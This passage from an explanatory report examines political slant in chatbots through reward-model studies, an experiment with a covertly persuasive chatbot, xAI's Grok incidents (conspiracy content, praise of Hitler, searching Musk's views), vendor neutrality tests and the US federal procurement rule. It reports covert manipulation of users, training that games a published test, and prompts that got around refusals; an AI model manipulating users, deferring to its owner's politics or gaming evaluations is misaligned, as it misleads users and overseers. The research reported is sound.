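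Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at MIT (2024) tested the link between truth and politics more directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They studied reward models, which score possible answers during post-training so that a chatbot learns to give the ones that score highly. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as school science questions and facts from Wikipedia. Very little of this material was political, and they removed what they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

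Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data. This seems to support Krugman, since the models were trained only to give true statements higher scores. The gap also usually grew with model size, whereas it should shrink if greater capability removes bias, although the largest of these models had only 6.9 billion parameters.

The results by topic fit Krugman's account less well. The lean was strong on climate, where experts do largely agree, but also on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about whose interests should come first, which facts about chemistry or geography cannot settle. The reward models preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes, one of Krugman's two examples. They also tended to prefer them on the death penalty, so the chatbots' opposition to it probably has another source.

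Fulay and colleagues could not explain the lean. They tested whether the false statements and the right-leaning ones shared superficial features, such as more negative words, and found that this might explain the results for only one of the four collections. The reward models may have learned quirks of the data instead of truth. An older OpenAI model wrote the political statements and may have written better ones for the side it favoured.

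Accuracy cannot explain a lean on questions of value. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose mainly questions of this kind, and Democrats also saw a lean, so readers were probably not just mistaking unwelcome facts for bias. Accuracy also does not easily explain why a model would reject a motion attributed to VOX after supporting the same text with no name attached. A party's name might be evidence of how the policy would work in practice, but it does not make the motion any less true.

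### Does slant change people's minds?

A slanted answer matters more if it persuades people. In an experiment before the 2024 election, registered American voters discussed politics with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The models' answers favoured Joe Biden whatever the voter's own politics, and the conversations moved voters towards him on average. But these voters discussed politics because the experiment required it, and people normally ask chatbots about other things.

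In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test AI persuasion in everyday use. They recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of these participants had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

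Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, and some of it would probably have faded.

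The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who probably saw more of them were no more persuaded. Even so, the covert chatbot's users were slightly more likely to think it was biased and slightly less willing to recommend it.

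The design may understate what a determined company could do, because the instructions were cautious and the researchers didn't retrain the model to be more persuasive. But they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects.

The left lean of commercial chatbots falls somewhere between these two conditions. It appears when a user asks about politics, so nobody has to insert it into a conversation about recipes, but the model isn't trying to persuade the user. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

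That is about half the effect of open persuasion, but it reaches only people who raise the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

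## Grok and its owner's attempts to change its politics

Elon Musk promoted Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI (now part of SpaceX), as a truth-seeking alternative to rivals he considers "woke". He complains publicly when he dislikes its political answers, so there is an unusually full record of what happened when xAI tried to change them.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that early versions of Grok named Musk, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin as the biggest threats to American democracy, and criticised Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media", meaning established news organisations. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed the system prompt so that Grok would ignore sources describing Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI said the employee had acted without authorisation,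 and reversed the change.

### The plan to rewrite the training data

In June 2025, Musk announced a much more ambitious remedy. xAI would use the next version of Grok, which would have "advanced reasoning", to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and removing mistakes, and then retrain the model on the result. His reason, quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, was that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage".

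Musk wanted a better model to remove the slant from the training text, so that its successor would never learn it. This goes further than the usual capability argument, which expects a better model to correct for slanted text when it answers a question. If his plan worked, each model would start from cleaner data than the last and could clean it further.

The model doing the correcting learned most of what it knows from the text it is supposed to correct. It can notice conflicting dates or a wrong sum, but an error that most of its sources share is much harder to find, because the model has probably learned the error too. Krestnikov's small models had this problem with false rules that were applied consistently.

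On questions of fact, a model that reasons well could correct some of the bias in its training data, much as historians correct for biased documents by comparing accounts and asking who had a reason to lie. It would be better able to do this if it could check claims against measurements or archives outside that data.

But somebody still has to decide what counts as an error. Musk asked users of X, his social network, to suggest "divisive facts" for retraining Grok, meaning claims that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Axios found Holocaust denial among the suggestions. If Grok had carefully reviewed everything and produced answers saying the established newspapers were mostly right about Musk, he would have had little reason to accept them, because he had already treated such answers as the fault to be fixed.

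### Instructions that misfired

A company can change a chatbot's instructions in minutes, without the expense of rewriting its training set. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false conspiracy theory, in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked Grok for a player's statistics.

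xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its system prompts and set up a monitoring team. SpaceDaily notes that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself accused the country's leaders of pushing for such a genocide.

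Users noticed the change because Grok brought up the theory in unrelated conversations. A model with better judgement might have mentioned it only when asked about South Africa, and the manipulation could then have lasted much longer.

A worse incident followed on 8 July, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Late on 7 July, a software update also reactivated some old instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). The update was live for 16 hours.

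xAI and Musk explained this in three different ways. The company's apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed the update and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. On 12 July he blamed the underlying model after all. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes him as saying that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

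All three explanations could be partly true. The old instructions told Grok to match the tone of posts on X, some users were trying to provoke it, and it had presumably read a lot of antisemitic text in training. But it is awkward for an owner to complain that a model is too compliant, because a model that readily follows its owner's instructions may also readily follow a stranger's.

The New York Times repeatedly put questions from an ideology survey to Grok to measure how xAI's updates changed its politics. According to FlowingData's summary, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right by 11 July, particularly those about government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk was complaining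 at the time that Grok was too "woke", so he probably did not want the leftward changes.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts. It was a stronger model that could reason at length and search the web as it did so. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its response concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

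Others reproduced Grok's searches for Musk's views. When a user asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". It also searched for his opinions when reasoning about abortion and immigration, but The Decoder reports that it did not do so when asked about the best type of mango.

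No published evidence shows that xAI told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. The model may have inferred that, because it belonged to Musk's company, a question about its own opinion was a question about his. If so, it reached its owner's view by reasoning, the ability Musk had expected to make it independent of biased sources. The AI researcher Simon Willison, who also documented the searches, thought Grok 4's capabilities were impressive, but he told the Associated Press that people buying software "don't want surprises", such as a model searching unprompted for what Musk thinks (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

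### Grokipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk said its goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Grokipedia is the closest public example of what Grok produces when it rewrites existing knowledge, though it is not the rewritten training set Musk had described.

Much of Grokipedia was copied from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of the 885,279 articles available at its launch and compared them with Wikipedia. About 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also had passages identical to Wikipedia's, and one on an Indian power station reproduced a grammatical mistake. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from Wikipedia than other articles did.

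The sources also differed. Among Grokipedia articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Separate ratings of website quality gave a similar result, which matters because Wikipedia's blacklist is a rather unfair standard for judging a rival and Triedman does paid work for Wikipedia's parent organisation.

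*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested for slant in articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four LLM judges rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). On average, the judges considered 39% of Grokipedia's articles biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties and was harsher on those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia favoured politicians from parties that support gay rights, though its slant was weaker.

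Grok 4, one of the judges, also rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, with average scores of 0.42 and 0.38 when the direction of the bias is ignored. The gap is small, and nobody has checked the ratings against human ones. Still, if a model can recognise slant in text that Grok wrote, a lack of ability can't fully explain the slant. It may come from the instructions or sources that xAI used to produce the articles, which outsiders cannot see.

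A later audit found a more complicated pattern. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared articles about 1,614 American politicians. A program estimated the probability that the author of each sentence supported conservatives, and the probability that the author supported liberals. The lean of an article is the difference between the two averages:

lean = average P(supports conservatives) − average P(supports liberals)

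Grokipedia leaned further right than Wikipedia in nine out of ten articles about Republicans, but in only about half of those about Democrats. For example, Wikipedia says neutrally that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which was enough to raise the estimated probability that the author was conservative from almost 0 to almost 1.

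Koch and Posztos explain the difference by the politicians' own ideology. For the 1,022 who had served in Congress, they used a score based on voting records, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative):

shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia ≈ 0.067 + 0.227 × score

A conservative at +0.5 therefore shifts right by about 0.18, while a liberal at −0.5 shifts left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at about −0.3, which is why Democrats on average hardly moved. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party. Their conclusion is slightly generous, since the formula also moves a politician at the exact centre to the right.

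Another test was whether Grokipedia favours Musk's allies. Articles about 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. The difference is not statistically significant. The program also cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions in more detail, so some of the shifts may reflect more detail rather than bias.

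Grokipedia's mistakes can now spread without anyone correcting them. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found no sign by August that any article had changed since 24 April. Before that date, Grok's own automated systems had submitted more than half of the edit requests in their sample. They cite an estimate that other AI systems had used Grokipedia as a source about 356,000 times by March, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia. If developers also train on Grokipedia's articles, part of Musk's rewritten corpus will reach models he doesn't own.

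### Where tests place Grok

Independent tests conflict on whether Grok leans left or right. The American readers in Hall's second round placed it furthest left, even after xAI's changes in July 2025.

The Washington Post's test in June 2026 put Grok 4.3 slightly to the left. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, Grok offered only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27%. The test had 30 questions, so the gap between left and right was just two answers. Grok often took a side, but not always the same one. Claude had almost the same left-only share but never gave only right-leaning arguments.

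*PoliticsBench* (2026) found similar swings in role-played scenarios, scored from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The other seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models, so a user would see few answers that close to the centre. With that much variation and only 20 scenarios, Grok's average was not statistically different from zero.

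Two tests of Grok's political bias reached opposite results, but they measured different things. News Times reports that, among the answers to news questions that Forum AI judged biased, Grok's mostly tilted right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left. Grok also made at least one factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, the worst rate of the four, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of truth-seeking. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments models mention, put first and develop at length, and placed Grok 4 on the libertarian left with every other model. But Grok 4 opened with the left-wing side on economic questions only 52.3% of the time, so its place on the economic left rests on a very small margin.

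The choice of issues probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, producing about 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Grok was the exception and differed significantly on migration, crime and gender.

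The underlying study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), scored positions from −2 (against a proposal) to +2 (in favour). On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the other five models averaged +0.83. Across all the issues, however, Grok's positions correlated with those of the other models at an average of 0.63. A test with many questions about gender or migration will therefore place Grok further right than a test mostly about other subjects.

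Grok's answer on transgender rights in the Post's test contained only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention on that subject. That is plausible, though text from X could have had the same effect. If xAI did intervene, it has become better at steering Grok's answers since July 2025, when its updates moved many answers on social issues to the left.

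Grok's history suggests that an owner can change a model's politics quickly but imprecisely, though the imprecision may not last. Rozado's RightwingGPT showed that moving a model to the right is not especially difficult. xAI has a harder task because it wants Grok to share Musk's views on some subjects while remaining accurate, popular and acceptable to advertisers and business customers.

### Two capable models, two sets of candidates

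In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for. Convovo told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to the prompt quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Both models could search the web. Convovo asked each model about 479 races, three times per race. The table is based on the counts in 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026).

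| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |

Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of races. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok's search results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

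Without web search, the contrast largely disappeared. In a test of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, while Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat three times. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, concludes that GPT's preference is already in its weights, while Grok's depends mainly on what it searches for and finds. The conclusion about GPT is well supported, but Grok's refusals make its own preference hard to judge. Convovo also found about 1,240 hidden tokens (units of text) in a request to Grok, and these tokens may have contained instructions from xAI.

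Ordinary users would rarely see such answers because the consumer versions of both chatbots refused the same question, although Parikh says simple prompts got around the refusals. There is also no correct answer to whom someone should vote for. But the test is relevant to the hope that capable models will overcome bias by comparing sources and reasoning. Both models were highly capable and could search the same web, yet with search Grok went from refusing to answer to recommending Republicans, while GPT still recommended Democrats.

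## Training for neutrality at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US federal rule

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their chatbots to stay neutral on politics, and in late 2025 each published a test of how neutral its chatbots were. A July 2025 executive order had already required US federal agencies to buy only language models that met an official definition of neutrality.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

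OpenAI chose 100 topics from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles and parenting. It wrote five questions on each topic, about 500 in all. Of each five, one was neutral, two were mildly slanted (one liberal, one conservative), and two were emotionally charged (again one from each side). On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one contains the phrase "racist border militarization".

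A judge model then looked for five kinds of bias in each answer:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for just one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

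The judge combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI also prepared reference answers that followed its published rules for ChatGPT. The grading is strict enough that even these answers did not score 0.

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones, which would put them between 0.075 and 0.097, depending on which older model is the baseline. The scores of the two older models fit poorly with the idea that capability removes bias. OpenAI built o3 to reason at length before answering, and it was much stronger than GPT-4o on hard problems, but it scored worse on bias.

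Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. That would fit the left lean that American readers saw in OpenAI's models. But the five questions on a topic often differ in more than tone. For example, one set includes a charged liberal question about "family values" and abortion, while its neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", which is much easier to answer calmly.

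The score also doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that always favoured the left could get the same result as one that favoured whichever side the user was on. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a critical article on the test, argues that what OpenAI calls bias looks more like sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This fairly describes the second item on the list, but one-sided coverage is bias in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI found it was among the three most common faults.

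OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. The figure is so low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 2% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 0.5% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on how well GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, judged the answers. OpenAI used its reference answers to check the judge but doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people.

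### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for unequal treatment that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposite political sides. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The prompts cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence.

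Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, scored each pair of answers on how similar they were in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The judge separately recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused. The table gives the main results from November 2025.

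| Model | Even-handedness (%) | System prompt used |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | None |
| Grok 4 | 96 | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89 | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | Meta's |

The first four are too close to rank. The test conditions may have hurt GPT-5's result, because it had no system prompt and Anthropic set it to reason only a little. The Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. But Gemini came first without one.

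Llama 4's score is surprisingly low, given that Meta had described removing bias as its goal for those models. The score also depends most on the judge, since Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4 when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed although one only acknowledged that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down, which seems the better reading of the test's standard.

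Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time when grading even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people. That may be right, but two models trained on much the same text can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

A larger limitation of Anthropic's test is that most of its prompts already take one side, so it measures how well a model helps partisans on both sides. A model could write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans and still take sides when a user asks an open question. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but a later version of Grok often took a side in the Washington Post's test.

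### The scores in 2026

Anthropic still reports this test for its new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for the previous model, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one.

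The improvement disappears when the models are given the system prompt that ordinary users get. Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, did about as well as Fable 5 and Opus 5, although it acknowledged opposing views more often than any other recent Claude model. A few sentences of instruction in the prompt had apparently brought the older models up to the same level.

In October, shortly before the midterm elections, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no mention of the number of prompt pairs, the judge or the margin of error for these scores in the pages it checked. The site then tested Sonnet and Haiku itself, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed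 on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This test neither confirms nor refutes the 99%, because its design differed from Anthropic's and even a perfect result on 36 pairs would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%. In repeated trials, the site found stronger evidence of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested only one pair.

The Post's and Convovo's tests of OpenAI's 2026 models gave less reassuring results than the company's own 2025 tests. However, the Post and Convovo required the models to give a short answer or make a choice, which OpenAI's questions do not do.

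Scores of 98% or 99% also leave little room to measure improvement, so Anthropic's 1,350 pairs would hardly show it if the next Claude model were fairer than this one. A harder test might still separate models that now look the same.

### Capability or training

Both companies train their models for the behaviour they measure. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used what it calls character training, which rewards a model for answers that better match a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that someone could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Others are to explain different perspectives with nuance and to respect both traditional and progressive values. OpenAI designed its evaluation to "test and train" its models and to guide specific fixes.

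The published results mostly suggest that the gains came from this training and the instructions that accompany it. Anthropic tested its Claude models with and without extended thinking, which lets them reason before they answer, and found no significant improvement. This comparison is cleaner than most because each model's weights were the same both times. Haiku, the smallest of the three models, and Opus, the largest, both reportedly scored 99%, although scores so near the maximum could hide a difference. OpenAI's o3 did worse than GPT-4o despite its better reasoning.

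Capability probably still helps. To pass Anthropic's test, a model has to make a good case for positions that may have few good defenses in its training text, and a weak model might manage this for only one side. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's other tests, so greater skill could explain some of its improvement in comedy and persuasion. But its training also differed, and Anthropic does not separate the two effects. It could separate them by training a small and a large model, each with and without the political traits, and comparing all four.

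Training aimed at a test can also raise the score by more than it improves the model. Anthropic has published its prompts and its instructions to the judge for others to use, which helps scrutiny but also means that any developer could train a model on them. The model could learn to give these prompts answers of matching length and structure without changing its answers to prompts that look different.

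Neither test would detect several of the problems that outside researchers have found. Both focus on American politics, and OpenAI's detailed evaluation used only American English, so it would not detect whether ChatGPT was more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias occur in other regions, but this does not show how much bias there is. OpenAI also left out web search, which led Grok to recommend Republicans when it had previously refused to choose a candidate. Anthropic grades only one answer to one short prompt, so its test would miss a model that becomes less even-handed during a long conversation.

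The tests also reward balance without separately rewarding accuracy. Suppose one user asks for research supporting the view that humans are warming the climate, and another asks for research supporting the opposite view. An accurate model will give the first user much more evidence, and a judge looking for similar strength of evidence may mark it down. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate, but accuracy is not one of the three things its test scores. OpenAI avoids part of the problem by requiring balance only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", but its judge model must then decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is often a political dispute itself.

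### The order on "woke AI"

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

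This exception makes the rule milder than its title suggests. A company can comply by being open about a model's ideological judgements, for example by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The word "intentionally" also narrows the ban on developers, because a model can lean left without anyone intending it, as a result of the web pages it learned from or the habits of its raters.

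When OpenAI released its test three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies still did not know how to comply. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's test as a response to the administration's campaign. The work began before the order, though the order may well have affected the timing. Anthropic had been reporting results on political bias since February 2025 and had been training Claude on political traits for a year before that.

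### What vendors must supply

The practical details came on 11 December 2025 from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. His memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It tells agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

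- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which usually covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If their planned use calls for it, agencies can request additional information, including the system prompt, details of content filters, and the methods and results of bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", the method Anthropic had published four weeks earlier. Agencies can also ask what training took place outside the United States and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy another government's rules. The supplier of a Chinese model would find it hard to give an answer to the second question that satisfied the US government.

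The memorandum sets no pass mark, whereas China's standard for public chatbots specifies the share of sensitive questions that a model must refuse or answer acceptably. An American developer could probably meet Vought's minimum with documents it already publishes, but the sanctions for violations are serious. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment and be able to end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays to remove the system. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable.

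Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they have interpreted the principles differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains one of the stricter versions. Under its contract clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This covers the model's behavior, whether or not the developer intended it. Contractors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, confirm every year that the system still complies, and fix at their own expense any material bias the government finds. If they don't, the department can withhold payment. The clause does not yet apply to the management and operating contracts the department uses for its national laboratories.

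The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, received more than 75 comments on a draft AI clause over the summer. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that an association of contractors said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", because many of them sell or run models that other companies built. The data company Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

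GSA removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy and objectivity first. They must still supply related documents and testing methods on request, and the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was, "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

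A day after GSA's deadline, the Pentagon issued a memo stating that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and supplying template wording for solicitations and contracts (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a particular purchase, so a vendor may face several definitions of neutrality even within one department.

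### A government's definition of neutrality

The order cites three examples. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a factual error, the second is plainly unequal treatment, and few people of any party would defend the third.

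The government's role as a customer is also a reasonable argument for the rule. Officials serve citizens of every political persuasion, so a model that drafts officials' letters or summarises public comments should not favour one party. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies offer other customers, but need not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Disclosure requires fairly little of companies, and could benefit everyone if they publish more system prompts and test results. Neutrality is also partly achievable, since users saw less slant when researchers simply told existing models to be neutral.

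But the order takes a political position. It calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no dogma of the right. It associates DEI with concepts including unconscious bias and systemic racism. People disagree about these politically, but researchers can also study whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently. A truth-seeking model should report their findings, including the doubts, but an official who regards the whole subject as ideology could call that answer a violation of neutrality.

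The contract language is vague, which gives such an official leeway. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared the government could use the phrase to reject vendors over content it dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought even the final GSA clause left officials a little room to "force the hand of a vendor", though much less than the drafts had. Even if it never loses a contract, a company that expects the current administration to judge its model has a reason to make the model agree with the administration. Developers often sell versions of the same model to everyone, so other users could receive those answers too.

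The American rule still differs greatly from China's. It applies to models the government buys, lets vendors disclose a viewpoint instead of removing it, and does not require a model to endorse any official doctrine. But its meaning could change depending on who enforces it. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise, and a later administration could keep the same two principles but choose a different example of dogma.

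## Larger, newer and better-reasoning models compared with weaker ones

Most direct comparisons have found that more capable models are little better than weaker ones at avoiding slant, or are more slanted. These comparisons set larger models against smaller ones, newer models against older ones, and models that reason before answering against models that answer at once. Part of the result, though, comes from how researchers measure slant.

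### Size

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test in 2022. They trained seven models, with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, for varying lengths of time on human ratings of their answers. A language model wrote the test statements and labelled them. For example, it labelled "Climate change is real and a significant problem" as a statement liberals would accept. People who checked a sample overwhelmingly agreed with the labels.

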